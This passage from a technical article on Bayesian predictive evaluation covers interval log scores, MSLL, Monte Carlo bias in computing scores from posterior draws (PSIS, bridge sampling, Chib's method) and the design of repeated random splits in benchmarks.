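| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.38 |
| 1 | −0.92 | −0.96 |
| 2 | −1.61 | −1.62 |

Interval scores also need no correction when the models use different scales. The interval from 399.5 to 400.5 milliseconds is the same event as the interval from 0.3995 to 0.4005 seconds, and under a model of $\ln y$ its probability is the probability that $\ln y$ lies between ln 399.5 and ln 400.5. A wider interval has a higher probability and therefore a higher score, so both models must use the same intervals.

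Scores that are log probabilities also have a fixed zero point, the score of a model that gave probability 1 to everything that happened. Maat and Bloem measure them in bits, as the length of the message needed to communicate the outcome under the model (one nat is 1.44 bits). This lets them compare quite different models of whole-number outcomes, including one that predicts each binary digit of an outcome separately and has no density.

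When one model is discrete and the other continuous, an analyst has to compare the probabilities they assign to intervals, because a probability can't be compared directly with a density. Suppose that on a dry day one rainfall model gives a probability of 0.3 to exactly zero, while another gives a density of 0.1 per millimetre at zero. The first model appears to score 1.10 nats higher. If rainfall is measured in centimetres instead, the density becomes 1 per centimetre, and the second model appears to score 1.20 nats higher.

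Vehtari (2024), in *Nabiximols treatment efficiency*, works through a comparison of this type. The question came from an analyst who describes data from a trial of nabiximols, a cannabis-based medicine, in *Comparing different functional forms of the same outcome variable using LOO-CV*, a thread on Stan's forum. The outcome was the number of days, out of the previous 28, on which a participant had used illicit cannabis, which the analyst had treated as a continuous variable in one model and as a binomial count in another. Vehtari integrates the continuous model's density over the intervals from −0.5 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.5, and so on up to 28.5, which gives 29 probabilities to compare with the binomial ones.

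Burger (2026), in *Reference-based sensitivity analysis for bounded longitudinal outcomes*, does the same for three models of depression scores from 97 patients in a trial of a computerised therapy programme. The patients were assessed at up to four visits on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 63, and exact zeros are common. Of the three models, the first is an ordinary normal model, and the second is continuous but stays within the limits of the scale. The third, which Burger calls the mixed-boundary model, is continuous between the limits and gives separate probabilities to exactly 0 and exactly 63. Without adjustment, the third model would give a probability for a score of zero, and the other two would give a density.

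Burger fitted each model in its original form and changed only the scoring. Each patient's score is the log of the joint probability, under a model fitted to the other 96 patients, that every observed visit falls within half a point of its recorded value. The totals over all patients were as follows.

| Model | Summed log score | Difference from the best | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
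| Continuous, within limits | −928.01 | 0 | |
| Mixed-boundary | −931.90 | −3.89 | 2.10 |
| Normal | −956.08 | −28.07 | 13.80 |

Assigning explicit probabilities to the limits therefore did not improve prediction. The mixed-boundary model trailed by 0.04 nats per patient, less than two standard errors. The normal model trailed by 0.29, partly because it assigns probability to impossible scores such as −5. Burger does not clip or rescale the forecast to remove that probability, because that would mean scoring a different model from the one under test.

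Burger acknowledges that interval scoring can't distinguish a model that predicts exact zeros from one that spreads the same probability between −0.5 and 0.5. Neither the recorded scores nor a score based on them can show whether true zeros exist.

Burger approximates most of the leave-one-out fits by reweighting the posterior draws from the full data to remove the held-out patient's influence on the fit. The weights must use the original likelihood, because the patient influenced the fit through that likelihood. Only the score uses the interval probability.

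### Averages over several data sets

Papers that introduce a new method often test it on many data sets, but the average of its MLPDs over those data sets depends on the units of the targets. The average of −3.60 for song years and +3.73 for naval propulsion is 0.07, and it would change if someone measured the years in decades. The difference between two methods' averages does not depend on the units, provided that both methods have a score on every data set. If one of them lacks a result on the naval data, its average drops for a reason unrelated to its quality.

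The noise level of a data set affects even the difference between two methods' scores. Suppose the errors in method A's predicted means have a standard deviation of 0.10, those in method B's have a standard deviation of 0.05, and both methods report their total uncertainty correctly. B then scores 0.68 nats higher if the noise in the data has a standard deviation of 0.01, but only 0.004 nats higher if it has a standard deviation of 1. B improves the predicted mean by the same amount in both cases, but an average over the two data sets would depend almost entirely on the first. A significance test across data sets has the same weakness if it uses the sizes of the differences instead of their signs or ranks.

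Researchers who work on Gaussian processes, which are prior distributions over functions, use a score that makes the level easier to read. The standardised log loss of a held-out observation is

$$\text{SLL} = -\log p(y^* \mid D) + \log \mathcal{N}(y^* \mid \bar y, s^2)$$

where $\bar y$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the training outcomes. The second term is the log score of a trivial model that ignores the predictors and gives every case the same normal forecast. The average over the test set is the mean standardised log loss (MSLL). It is a loss, so lower is better. It is about 0 for a model no better than the trivial one and negative for a better one. With its sign reversed, it is the model's MLPD minus the trivial model's.

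A change of unit shifts both terms equally, so the MSLL has no unit. For a model whose normal forecasts all have the same, correct variance, it is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln r$, where $r$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the model leaves unexplained. On a data set of robot-arm movements, a linear regression left 7.5% of the variance unexplained and a Gaussian process left 1.1%. The formula gives −1.30 and −2.25, and the actual values were −1.29 and −2.25. Dividing outcomes by their training standard deviation before scoring gives something similar, except that the trivial model then scores about −1.42 instead of 0.

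Subtracting the trivial model's score doesn't affect a comparison of two models on one data set, because it changes both scores by the same amount. It also doesn't solve the noise problem. A model can reach an MSLL of −4 or lower on a data set with almost no noise, but only about −0.05 on one whose predictors explain a tenth of the variance, so the first data set still dominates any average. Subtraction doesn't solve the problem of spikes either, because the trivial model's score stays fixed while the spiky model's keeps rising.

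## How is the score computed from posterior draws, and how wrong can the computation be?

The predictive densities in the examples above came from formulas. Most Bayesian models have no such formula, so analysts approximate the density with draws from the posterior. Programs such as Stan produce these draws by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the parameter space that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The approximation is usually very good, but it is worst for observations with very low predictive density, which also affect the score most.

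### Average the densities first

1. Fit the model to the training data and keep $S$ posterior draws, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$.
2. For each held-out observation $y^*_i$, compute its log density under every draw.
3. Average the $S$ densities (not their logarithms), and take the logarithm of the average.
4. Average the results over the $m$ held-out observations.

$$\widehat{\text{MLPD}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^*_i \mid \theta_s)\right)$$

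Step 3 has a numerical trap. A density of $e^{-800}$ is too small for an ordinary floating-point number, so a computer rounds it to zero. The usual remedy, which Stan's *Held-Out Evaluation and Cross-Validation* describes, is the log-sum-exp function. If $\ell_s$ is the log density under draw $s$ and $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest of them, then

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} e^{\ell_s}\right) = \ell_{\max} + \log \sum_{s} e^{\ell_s - \ell_{\max}} - \log S$$

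The largest term in the sum is now exactly 1, so the sum can't underflow to zero. For two draws with log densities of −800 and −802, the result is −800.57, but a program that exponentiated first would return minus infinity.

The densities are averaged over posterior draws before taking the logarithm, because the Bayesian model's forecast is a mixture of the forecasts from each draw. If two draws give a held-out value densities of 0.2 and 0.02, the average density is 0.11 and its logarithm is −2.21. Averaging the two logarithms instead gives −2.76, which is the average score of the separate forecasts, each made as if the parameters were known.

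An expansion in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* implies that averaging the logarithms lowers the score by roughly half the posterior variance of the log density, which penalises a model for being uncertain about its parameters. In the earlier example, with a noise variance of 1 and a posterior variance of 3 for the mean, the correct log score is −1.61 for an observation at 0 and −3.61 for one at 4. Averaging the logarithms gives −2.42 and −10.42.

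Some analysts simulate new outcomes from the fitted model and smooth them into a density curve, which also works poorly. In a simulation in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016), averaging the model's predictive densities over only 50 posterior draws came closer to the true distribution, under the log score, than smoothing 20,000 simulated outcomes.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

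Suppose each posterior draw gives a held-out value a density of 0.2 or 0.02, with equal probability. The exact log score is −2.21. With one draw, the estimated score is either −1.61 or −3.91, and its average is −2.76. With two draws, the average is −2.48. More draws bring the average closer to −2.21, but it stays below that value.

The average density $\hat p$ is an unbiased estimate of the exact density $p$. The logarithm bends downwards, so an estimate that is too low costs more than an equally large overestimate gains. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $\log \hat p$ is at most $\log p$. A second-order expansion around $p$ gives the size of the bias:

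$$\log \hat p \approx \log p + \frac{\hat p - p}{p} - \frac{(\hat p - p)^2}{2p^2}$$

Over repeated runs the middle term averages zero, because $\hat p$ is unbiased, and the last term leaves

$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{\text{Var}(\hat p)}{2p^2}$$

The variance of $\hat p$ is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so doubling the draws halves the bias. The variance of $\log \hat p$ is about $\text{Var}(\hat p)/p^2$, so the size of the bias is about half the squared standard error of $\log \hat p$. An analyst can estimate this standard error from a single run by dividing the standard deviation of the densities by their mean and by the square root of the effective sample size (the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the correlated MCMC draws). In the example, 4,000 independent draws give a standard error of 0.013 and a bias of −0.00008, which is negligible.

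Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, advise against subtracting the estimated bias. The expansion is accurate only when the bias is small, and it understates the bias when a few draws dominate the average. The subtraction also adds noise.

### Observations far from the forecast

An outlier makes $p$ tiny and $\hat p$ erratic, and both worsen the bias. Suppose the data are normal with variance 1 and the posterior for their mean is centred on 0 with standard deviation 0.5. For an observation at 8, the draws near 1.6 contribute most to the average density, because they are the best compromise between being plausible under the posterior and being close to 8. They are 3.2 posterior standard deviations from the centre, and only about 3 draws in 4,000 lie that far out. The estimate therefore depends on how many of these draws the run happens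 to produce.

Gustafsson and Villani derive the bias for this kind of model. Let $c$ be the posterior variance of the mean divided by the noise variance, $D$ the distance of the observation from the posterior mean in noise standard deviations, and $K$ the number of variables in each observation. Then

$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{1}{2S}\left[\left(1 + \frac{c^2}{1+2c}\right)^{K/2} \exp\left(\frac{c\,D^2}{(1+c)(1+2c)}\right) - 1\right]$$

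where $S$ is the effective number of draws. The distance enters as its square inside an exponential. With $c = 0.25$, one variable and 4,000 draws, the formula gives these values:

| Distance $D$ | Exact log score | Approximate bias | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.03 | −0.000003 | 0.002 |
| 3 | −4.63 | −0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 6 | −15.43 | −0.015 | 0.18 |
| 8 | −26.63 | −0.65 | 1.1 |

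The last row gives only an order of magnitude, because the expansion breaks down when the errors are large. Gustafsson and Villani checked the formula by simulation with 50 draws and found that it held for distances up to about three standard deviations.

In a model this simple, only an extreme outlier causes a large bias. Large biases arise more easily in models with many variables, because even ordinary observations are far from the centre of a high-dimensional distribution. For $K = 20$ and the same $c$, an observation at a typical distance has a bias of −0.005, about 200 times as large as for one variable.

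### A difference of two marginal likelihoods

The joint density of a whole data set is a product of predictive densities, each conditional on the data before it. This chain rule holds for any model:

$$\log p(y_1, \dots, y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The left side is the log marginal likelihood, which some analysts use as a criterion for comparing models in its own right. If the first $t_0$ observations are the training data, their terms in the sum add up to their own log marginal likelihood. Subtracting it leaves the score of the rest:

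$$\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = \log p(y_1, \dots, y_T) - \log p(y_1, \dots, y_{t_0})$$

Gustafsson and Villani propose estimating the score from the right-hand side. This avoids averaging the density of an outlier over draws that mostly miss it. One way to compute a marginal likelihood, due to Siddhartha Chib, shows why. Bayes' rule can be rearranged to give the marginal likelihood at any parameter value $\theta^*$, and for a single new observation $y$ after data $D$ the difference becomes

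$$p(y \mid D) = p(y \mid \theta^*)\, \frac{p(\theta^* \mid D)}{p(\theta^* \mid D, y)}$$

In the model with noise variance 1 and posterior variance 3, take $y = 2$ and $\theta^* = 1$. The three densities are 0.242, 0.195 and 0.390, and $0.242 \times 0.195 / 0.390 = 0.121$, the density of a normal distribution with variance 4 at 2. The new observation's own density, 0.242, comes directly from the data model. Only the two posterior densities need draws, and the analyst can choose $\theta^*$ where draws are plentiful. Chib's method requires a model that suits Gibbs sampling, which updates a few parameters at a time. Bridge sampling is more general because it needs only the draws and the ability to evaluate prior times likelihood. It compares the posterior with a simple distribution fitted to the draws.

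### The third quarter of 1980

Gustafsson and Villani tested the two approaches on a vector autoregression, a model that predicts several time series from their own and each other's past. The data were US output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate for 243 quarters from 1959 to 2019. The first 43 quarters were for training, and the score covered the remaining 200. The task was to choose how strongly the prior pulls the model's coefficients towards their prior means.

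The usual estimator required 200 MCMC runs of 5,000 draws each, one run for each test quarter. The alternative required two marginal likelihoods, computed by Chib's method. The whole exercise was repeated five times with different random seeds, and the setting with the highest score was recorded.

| Estimator | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual estimator | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
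| Difference of marginal likelihoods | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The model and data were the same in every run, so the spread in the usual estimator's choices is entirely Monte Carlo error, the error from using a finite number of draws. Much of it came from the third quarter of 1980, when the federal funds rate fell unexpectedly during the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation under Paul Volcker. When that quarter's score was estimated 200 times, the estimates could differ by 4 to 5 nats, even with 20,000 draws per run. Over 200 test quarters, a difference that large in one quarter changes the mean score by 0.020 to 0.025 nats.

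Stable estimates could still be wrong, and the exact score of this model is unknown. But in a one-variable normal example with a known answer, both marginal-likelihood estimators had almost no bias, even at the most extreme outliers. Integrating out the variance by formula before averaging densities improved the average in that example, because each draw then contributes a heavy-tailed distribution instead of a normal one.

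The 1980 quarter no longer caused a problem when Gustafsson and Villani gave the vector autoregression heavy-tailed errors, from a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Across 50 runs of 2,000 draws, the usual estimator averaged −921.34 with a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with −921.22 and 0.14 for Chib's method and −921.20 and 0.09 for bridge sampling. For a single quarter without an outlier, the usual estimator was more precise, because the difference of two marginal likelihoods contains two independent errors. The advantage of the difference grows with the length of the test period, because it contains only those two errors however many quarters it covers.

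### Why one subtraction does not give an MLPD

In the time-series score, each quarter's forecast uses all earlier quarters, including earlier test quarters, whereas an MLPD over a random split uses only the training data to compute each test observation's density. Subtracting the log marginal likelihood of the training data from that of the full data would score the test observations jointly, which is equivalent to updating the model on each one before predicting the next.

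In the same normal model, with noise variance 1 and posterior variance 3, the test pairs (2, 2) and (2, −2) both total −4.22 when their values are scored separately, because the predictive density is symmetric around 0. Scored jointly, they total −3.38 and −6.81. Conditioning on the first 2 moves the predictive mean for the second value to 1.5, so a second value of 2 has a much higher density than −2. Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things, and only separate scoring gives the MLPD.

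To get an MLPD from marginal likelihoods, the analyst has to add one test observation at a time to the training data:

$$\log p(y^*_i \mid D) = \log p(D, y^*_i) - \log p(D)$$

Computing the predictive densities of $m$ test observations from marginal likelihoods takes $m + 1$ marginal likelihoods, each from its own fit, while averaging densities over posterior draws takes only one fit. It therefore makes sense to use marginal likelihoods only for the few test observations whose estimated standard error is large.

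### Leave-one-out scores from a single fit

Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) has a cost problem of its own, because it needs a separate posterior for every observation. Importance sampling avoids the refits. The posterior without observation $i$ is proportional to the full posterior divided by $p(y_i \mid \theta)$, so draws from the full posterior can stand in for it if each one gets the weight $1/p(y_i \mid \theta_s)$. The weighted average of the densities then simplifies to

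$$p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) \approx \frac{S}{\sum_{s} 1/p(y_i \mid \theta_s)}$$

where $y_{-i}$ is the data without observation $i$. For densities of 0.2 and 0.02 the weights are 5 and 50, and the estimate is 0.036, or −3.31 on the log scale. The simple average, −2.21, would be too high, because both draws come from a posterior that has already learned from $y_i$.

The draw that fits the observation worst has 91% of the weight. A few draws can dominate like this when an observation is surprising under the model. In *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models*, Silva and Zanella (2022) note that the variance of this estimator can be infinite even in simple models. They propose sampling instead from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors, which gives a finite variance under weak conditions.

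The most widely used fix is Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS), the method behind Stan's LOO scores. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which runs separately for each observation.

1. Compute the $S$ weights and pick out the largest. With 4,000 draws these are the top 189.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, to those weights.
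3. Replace them with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, none larger than the largest original weight.
4. Compute the weighted average of the densities with the new weights.

The fit in step 2 also produces a shape parameter, $k$, which measures how heavy the tail is. A tail with shape $k$ has finite moments only up to order $1/k$, so the variance of the weights is infinite above $k = 0.5$ and their mean is infinite above 1. Between those values, the error of a plain average over $S$ draws shrinks as $S^{k-1}$. Halving the error takes about ten times as many draws at $k = 0.7$ and about a thousand times as many at $k = 0.9$, compared with four times when the variance is finite. Vehtari and colleagues treat an estimate as reliable when $k$ is below the smaller of 0.7 and $1 - 1/\log_{10} S$. This threshold is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 from a little over 2,000.

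A high $k$ means that removing the observation would change the posterior a lot, so the full posterior poorly approximates the posterior without it. According to the glossary for Stan's LOO software, very high values often indicate an outlier, a misspecified model or a data processing mistake. The standard advice is to refit the model without each flagged observation and average that observation's density over the new draws. But this average is the same estimator that does badly with outliers, and flagged observations are often outliers.

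Gustafsson and Villani show the consequences on records of 35 Scottish hill races. Both models are linear regressions that predict finishing time from distance and climb. They differ only in the prior variance of the regression coefficients, which is either 2 or 500 times the noise variance. A formula gives the exact LOO scores. With 1,000 draws per run, PSIS flagged about 2.4 races on average. When the scores of the flagged races came from refits, the estimates for the two models overlapped across several hundred runs, so which model scored higher could depend on the random seed. The worst race was Knock Hill. When those scores came from bridge sampling instead, the estimates for the two models separated clearly, and most of the remaining variation came from the races that PSIS had not flagged.

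### How large the errors get

Vehtari and Bockting ran each of several LOO methods 100 times, with 4,000 draws per fit, on up to 37 pairs of model and data set. They deliberately included many hard cases, so their results don't show how often the methods fail in ordinary use. Their reference was a method they call the CV bridge, which estimates the ratio $p(y)/p(y_{-i})$ directly from the draws of both fits, with and without observation $i$. Estimating the ratio directly cancels much of the error that would add up if the two marginal likelihoods were estimated separately.

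Refitting was accurate when the model fit the data well and no observation or group had extreme influence. In 18 of 19 such cases, its bias summed over all the data was at most 0.36 nats. Three of the models with 262 observations show how much this accuracy depends on the model's fit.

| Model | Error of refitting every observation | Error of PSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson model, "phase2a" | −78 | +61 |
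| Poisson model of cockroach counts | −17 | +21 |
| Negative-binomial model of the same counts | within about 1 | within about 1 |

Refitting and PSIS have errors of opposite sign because PSIS takes minus the logarithm of an average weight, so Jensen's inequality makes its score too high instead of too low. Refitting therefore exaggerates how badly a thin-tailed model predicts its outliers, while PSIS understates it. Quadrupling the draws for the first model only reduced the error of refitting from −78 to −69. PSIS was accurate whenever every $k$ was at most 0.7. Above that threshold, its bias was usually 4 to 17 times larger than the same run's estimate of that bias, so a high $k$ is a reason to distrust both the score and its reported standard error.

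The score was even harder to compute accurately when whole groups were left out. In two models of pupil measurements, with up to 120 observations per group, the score from refitting was off by about −48 nats. Integrating out the group's own parameters, instead of sampling them, removed the error in one model and reduced it to −30 nats in the other.

Vehtari and Bockting suggest trusting an estimate from refits if its predicted error, which combines the standard error and the bias, is below 1 nat for the sum over all observations, or 0.02 for an MLPD over 50 test observations. The standard error needs care because all the test observations in a split share the same draws. A draw that raises the density of one tends to raise others too, so the errors don't average out as independent errors would. In Vehtari and Bockting's PSIS runs, treating the errors as independent gave standard errors between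 0.58 and 0.95 times the actual spread. Repeating the fit with a few different seeds and comparing the MLPDs avoids this problem, though it cannot reveal a bias that all the runs share.

The limit of 1 nat is a convention, and the tolerable error depends on the gap between the models' scores. If a negative-binomial model outscores a Poisson model by far more than the predicted error, or if simple checks already show that the Poisson model doesn't fit, there is little reason to compute the Poisson score precisely.

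## What do repeated random splits estimate, and how should the data be split?

Even without Monte Carlo error, the MLPD depends on which observations are in the test set. The Boston Housing data have 506 observations, so a 90/10 split leaves about 51 for testing, and two or three hard-to-predict observations can shift the average. Averaging over repeated random splits reduces this dependence. It also changes what the score measures, because each repeat refits the model to different data.

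### The designs

With repeated random splits, the analyst draws $m$ of the $n$ observations at random as a test set, fits each model to the rest, and does this $J$ times. If $T_j$ is the test set of split $j$, a model's average score is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in T_j} \log p(y_i \mid D_{-T_j})$$

where $D_{-T_j}$ is the data without the test set $T_j$. The other common designs use the same formula with a different rule for choosing the test sets. In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data once into $K$ equal parts and uses each part in turn as the test set. LOO is the case in which every part is a single observation.

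| Design | Fits per model | Share of data in training | How often each observation is tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 90/10 split | 1 | 90% | once for a tenth of them, never for the rest |
| 20 random 90/10 splits | 20 | 90% | twice on average, but unevenly |
| 10-fold cross-validation | 10 | 90% | once |
| 10-fold, repeated twice | 20 | 90% | twice |
| LOO | $n$, or one with an approximation | all but one observation | once |

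Random splits test some observations more often than others because each split is drawn independently of the earlier ones. With 20 splits at 90/10, an observation has a 12% chance of never being in a test set. In the Boston data, about 62 observations would never be tested and about 22 would be tested five times or more. Running 10-fold cross-validation twice also takes 20 fits, but it tests every observation exactly twice. Random splitting, however, lets the analyst choose the test fraction and the number of repeats separately, whereas in K-fold cross-validation $K$ fixes both.

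### One fitted model or a way of modelling

A hospital about to use a risk model it has fitted wants to know how well that model will predict. This is measured by $\text{elpd}(D)$, the elpd for one new observation of the model fitted to the hospital's data $D$. A researcher proposing a new kind of model wants to know how well it predicts on typical data sets of a given size $n$, which is measured by the average of $\text{elpd}(D)$ over data sets $D$ of that size from the same source.

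Williams takes this distinction from a list of questions that Thomas Dietterich drew up in 1998. Comparing predictors means comparing models that are already fitted, so the main source of chance is the choice of test cases. Comparing learning algorithms means comparing procedures that turn a data set into a fitted model, so the choice of training set is a source of chance too. Dietterich also asked whether the comparison concerns one task or many, and whether there are enough data to set some aside. If there aren't, the analyst has to reuse the data by resampling.

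If an analyst makes a single split and then uses the model fitted to the training part, the test score estimates that model's elpd. With repeated splits, the analyst usually discards all $J$ fitted models and refits to the full data. *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) shows that, for linear regression, the average score is a better estimate of average performance over data sets than of this final model's performance.

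A simple example shows why. Suppose we have 25 observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and we fit a model with a flat prior on that mean. The model predicts with a normal distribution centred on the sample average, so its elpd depends on how far that average is from the true mean, which we can't know from the data. If we add 0.4 to every observation, each held-out value stays the same distance from the training average, so every split gives exactly the same score. But if the sample average equalled the true mean before the shift, the fitted model now scores 0.077 nats lower on new data.

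For least-squares regression with normal noise of constant variance, scored by squared error, Bates and colleagues prove that the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted model's true error, given the predictor values. The estimate depends on the outcomes only through the residuals, the true error depends on them only through the fitted coefficients, and in this model the residuals and coefficients are independent. An analyst would therefore learn as much about the fitted model's error by cross-validating another sample of outcomes at the same predictor values. The proof also covers a single split followed by a refit. It extends to the log score if the noise variance is known and the prior on the coefficients is flat, because the score is then a function of the same residuals.

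This matters less when the number of parameters stays fixed as the data set grows, because the fitted model's error soon gets so close to the average that one estimate works for both. The gap persists when the number of parameters grows with the data, as Bates and colleagues demonstrate with 100 observations and 20 predictors. The theorem covers only linear models, but it is a good reason to report repeated-split scores as evidence about a modelling procedure rather than about one set of fitted parameters.

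### Where the variation comes from

The training set, the test set and, for many models, the random seed change from one split to the next. The seed sets a neural network's starting weights, the order in which it sees the data, or the path of an MCMC run. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, initial weights and the choice of tuning settings all markedly affect benchmark results. An analyst who draws a new seed for each split averages over seeds as well as splits. That suits a claim about a procedure, since other users will run it with different seeds.

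Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, measured how much the training set and the seed together make scores vary. They kept one test set fixed, drew 50 training sets of each size, and trained several kinds of Bayesian neural network on each. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score that compares the forecast's whole cumulative distribution with the outcome. For a single network that also learns the noise level, one run was often a poor guide to the average of the 50. At the worst training size, a run came within 10% of that average only 14% of the time on a data set of robot-arm movements and 5.9% of the time on a data set of bicycle rentals. More training data did not always reduce the instability. On the robot-arm data it peaked at 500 training observations, even when they used only 20 or 30 of the repeats. Networks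 that got their uncertainty from averaging over random weights or random dropout were usually much steadier.

### More repeats, same data

Let $V$ be the variance of the score from one random split, and let $C$ be the covariance between the scores from two different splits of the same data. Afendras and Markatou (2015), in *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators*, show that these are the same for every split and every pair of splits, so the average over $J$ splits has variance

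$$\frac{V - C}{J} + C$$

Only the first term shrinks as $J$ grows. If $C$ is half of $V$, the variance falls as follows:

| Number of splits | Variance, as a share of $V$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.525 |
| 100 | 0.505 |
| No limit | 0.50 |

Twenty splits bring the variance within 5% of its floor, and 80 more reduce it very little further. This is because, as $J$ grows, the average approaches the mean score over all possible splits, which is fixed for a given data set. $C$ is the variance of that mean across data sets from the same source.

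If one observation in a hundred is an outlier, a data set of 100 observations has a 0.37 probability of containing none. An analyst could split a data set with no outliers ten thousand times without ever testing a model on one. More repeats are still useful when a different random seed might otherwise change the conclusion. But they also shrink the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{J}$, while the uncertainty about new data hardly changes. This difference matters for any significance test over the splits.

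### Training on fewer data

A model trained on 90% of the data usually predicts a little worse than one trained on all of it. Afendras and Markatou point out that this bias does not depend on the number of repeats. It does not cancel when two models are compared, because having less training data hurts a model more when it has more parameters to estimate.

Suppose the data are normal with mean 0.2 and variance 1. Model A assumes the mean is 0, and model B estimates it with a flat prior. A's expected score is 0.02 nats below that of the true distribution for any training set size. B's is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 1/n)$ nats below it with $n$ training observations. So with 40 observations in total, which model has the higher expected score depends on how many the analyst uses for training.

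| Training observations | Expected lead of B, in nats |
|---|---|
| 40 (all the data) | +0.0077 |
| 36 (90%) | +0.0063 |
| 32 (80%) | +0.0046 |
| 20 (50%) | −0.0044 |

B is the better model to fit to all 40 observations, but A scores higher on average with half-and-half splits. In large samples, estimating $k$ parameters lowers a correct model's mean log predictive density by roughly $k/(2n)$ nats per observation. Ten extra parameters therefore lower it by about 0.05 nats with 100 training observations and 0.005 with 1,000.

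Rankings of neural networks also change with training size. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained six methods on random subsets of five data sets. They compared dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and averages the resulting predictions, with deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks. On the Energy data, the probability that dropout had the better average CRPS was 1.00 with 50 training observations and 0.02 with 200. On the Concrete data, it was 0.84 with 50, 0.45 with 200 and 0.95 with 500. These probabilities are probably too confident. Each data set had one fixed test set, so they don't account for variation from the choice of test cases. The larger training subsets also overlapped heavily, since two random subsets of 500 from the 721 available Concrete observations share about 347.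 The reversal on Energy is still far too large for these problems to explain, so a ranking at one training size is weak evidence about the ranking at another.

The best test fraction depends on how the analyst weighs this bias against noise. The Yacht data have 308 observations, so a 10% test set contains 31. If the difference between two models' log scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 across cases, the mean difference on one such test set has a standard error of 0.09, which is larger than many differences that papers report. A larger test set reduces that noise but leaves less data for training. Afendras and Markatou find that training on half of the data gives the lowest variance for several simple forecasts, including regression scored by squared error. They don't consider the log score, and their criterion ignores the bias because, they argue, one can correct for it. Few analysts make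 that correction, and in the example above an even split leads to the wrong choice of model.

If the analyst will refit the models to the full data, training on 80% or 90% of it is a sensible default. Small test sets make the estimates noisy, but averaging over repeated splits removes part of this noise. When the ranking looks close, running the comparison at two training sizes helps. If the simpler model's lead shrinks as the training set grows, the more complex model may predict better when both are fit to the full data.

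### The habit of 20 splits

In papers on Bayesian neural networks, 20 random 90/10 splits became the custom after Hernández-Lobato and Adams used them in 2015. They used fewer splits on their two largest data sets, where results vary less from split to split because the test sets are large (4,573 observations for the protein data). Later papers reused the data sets, the network with 50 hidden units and sometimes the splits. For example, *SLANG* (2018), which proposed another approximation to the posterior, reused the 20 splits of an earlier paper.

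Using the same splits makes a comparison fairer only if the methods are also run under the same conditions. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that researchers had often trained new methods until they converged but trained the baselines for a fixed number of steps. When Mukhoti and colleagues gave dropout the same conditions as the new methods, it matched or beat methods whose inventors had reported beating it. Copying baseline scores from older papers can also make a comparison unfair. *BALI* (2024) used 20 random splits for its own method but took the scores of four competitors from their original papers.

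Papers from 2026 still follow this custom, with many variations. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) keeps the 20 random 90/10 splits and reports standard errors. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) uses ten such splits and reports standard deviations, which are 3.2 times as large as the standard errors would be. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) uses 50 repeats, each with a new split and new starting weights. Other papers train on a smaller share of the data. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) uses 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) uses 60%, 20% and 20%. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which uses 20 splits at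 80/20, warns against comparing its scores directly with those in other publications because performance varies so much across splits. Different training shares are another reason to avoid such comparisons.

### Tuning and preprocessing inside every split

Any step that learns from the data is part of the modelling procedure, so the analyst has to repeat it on each training set. Otherwise the test observations influence the model before it is scored on them.

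Choosing predictors before splitting the data is the classic leak. With 50 outcomes and 1,000 candidate predictors, all pure noise, the strongest correlation between a predictor and the outcome in the full data will typically be about 0.45 by chance. If the analyst picks that predictor before splitting, every training set and every test set contains part of the same chance correlation, and the predictor appears to add about 0.1 nats per observation. Choosing the predictor afresh in each training set removes that gain, because a chance correlation in the training set rarely holds in the test set. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, list scaling the data before the split as another leak. Its effect is usually small, and it is easy to avoid. Hernández-Lobato and Adams computed the means and variances for scaling from each training set and undid the scaling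 of the targets before scoring.

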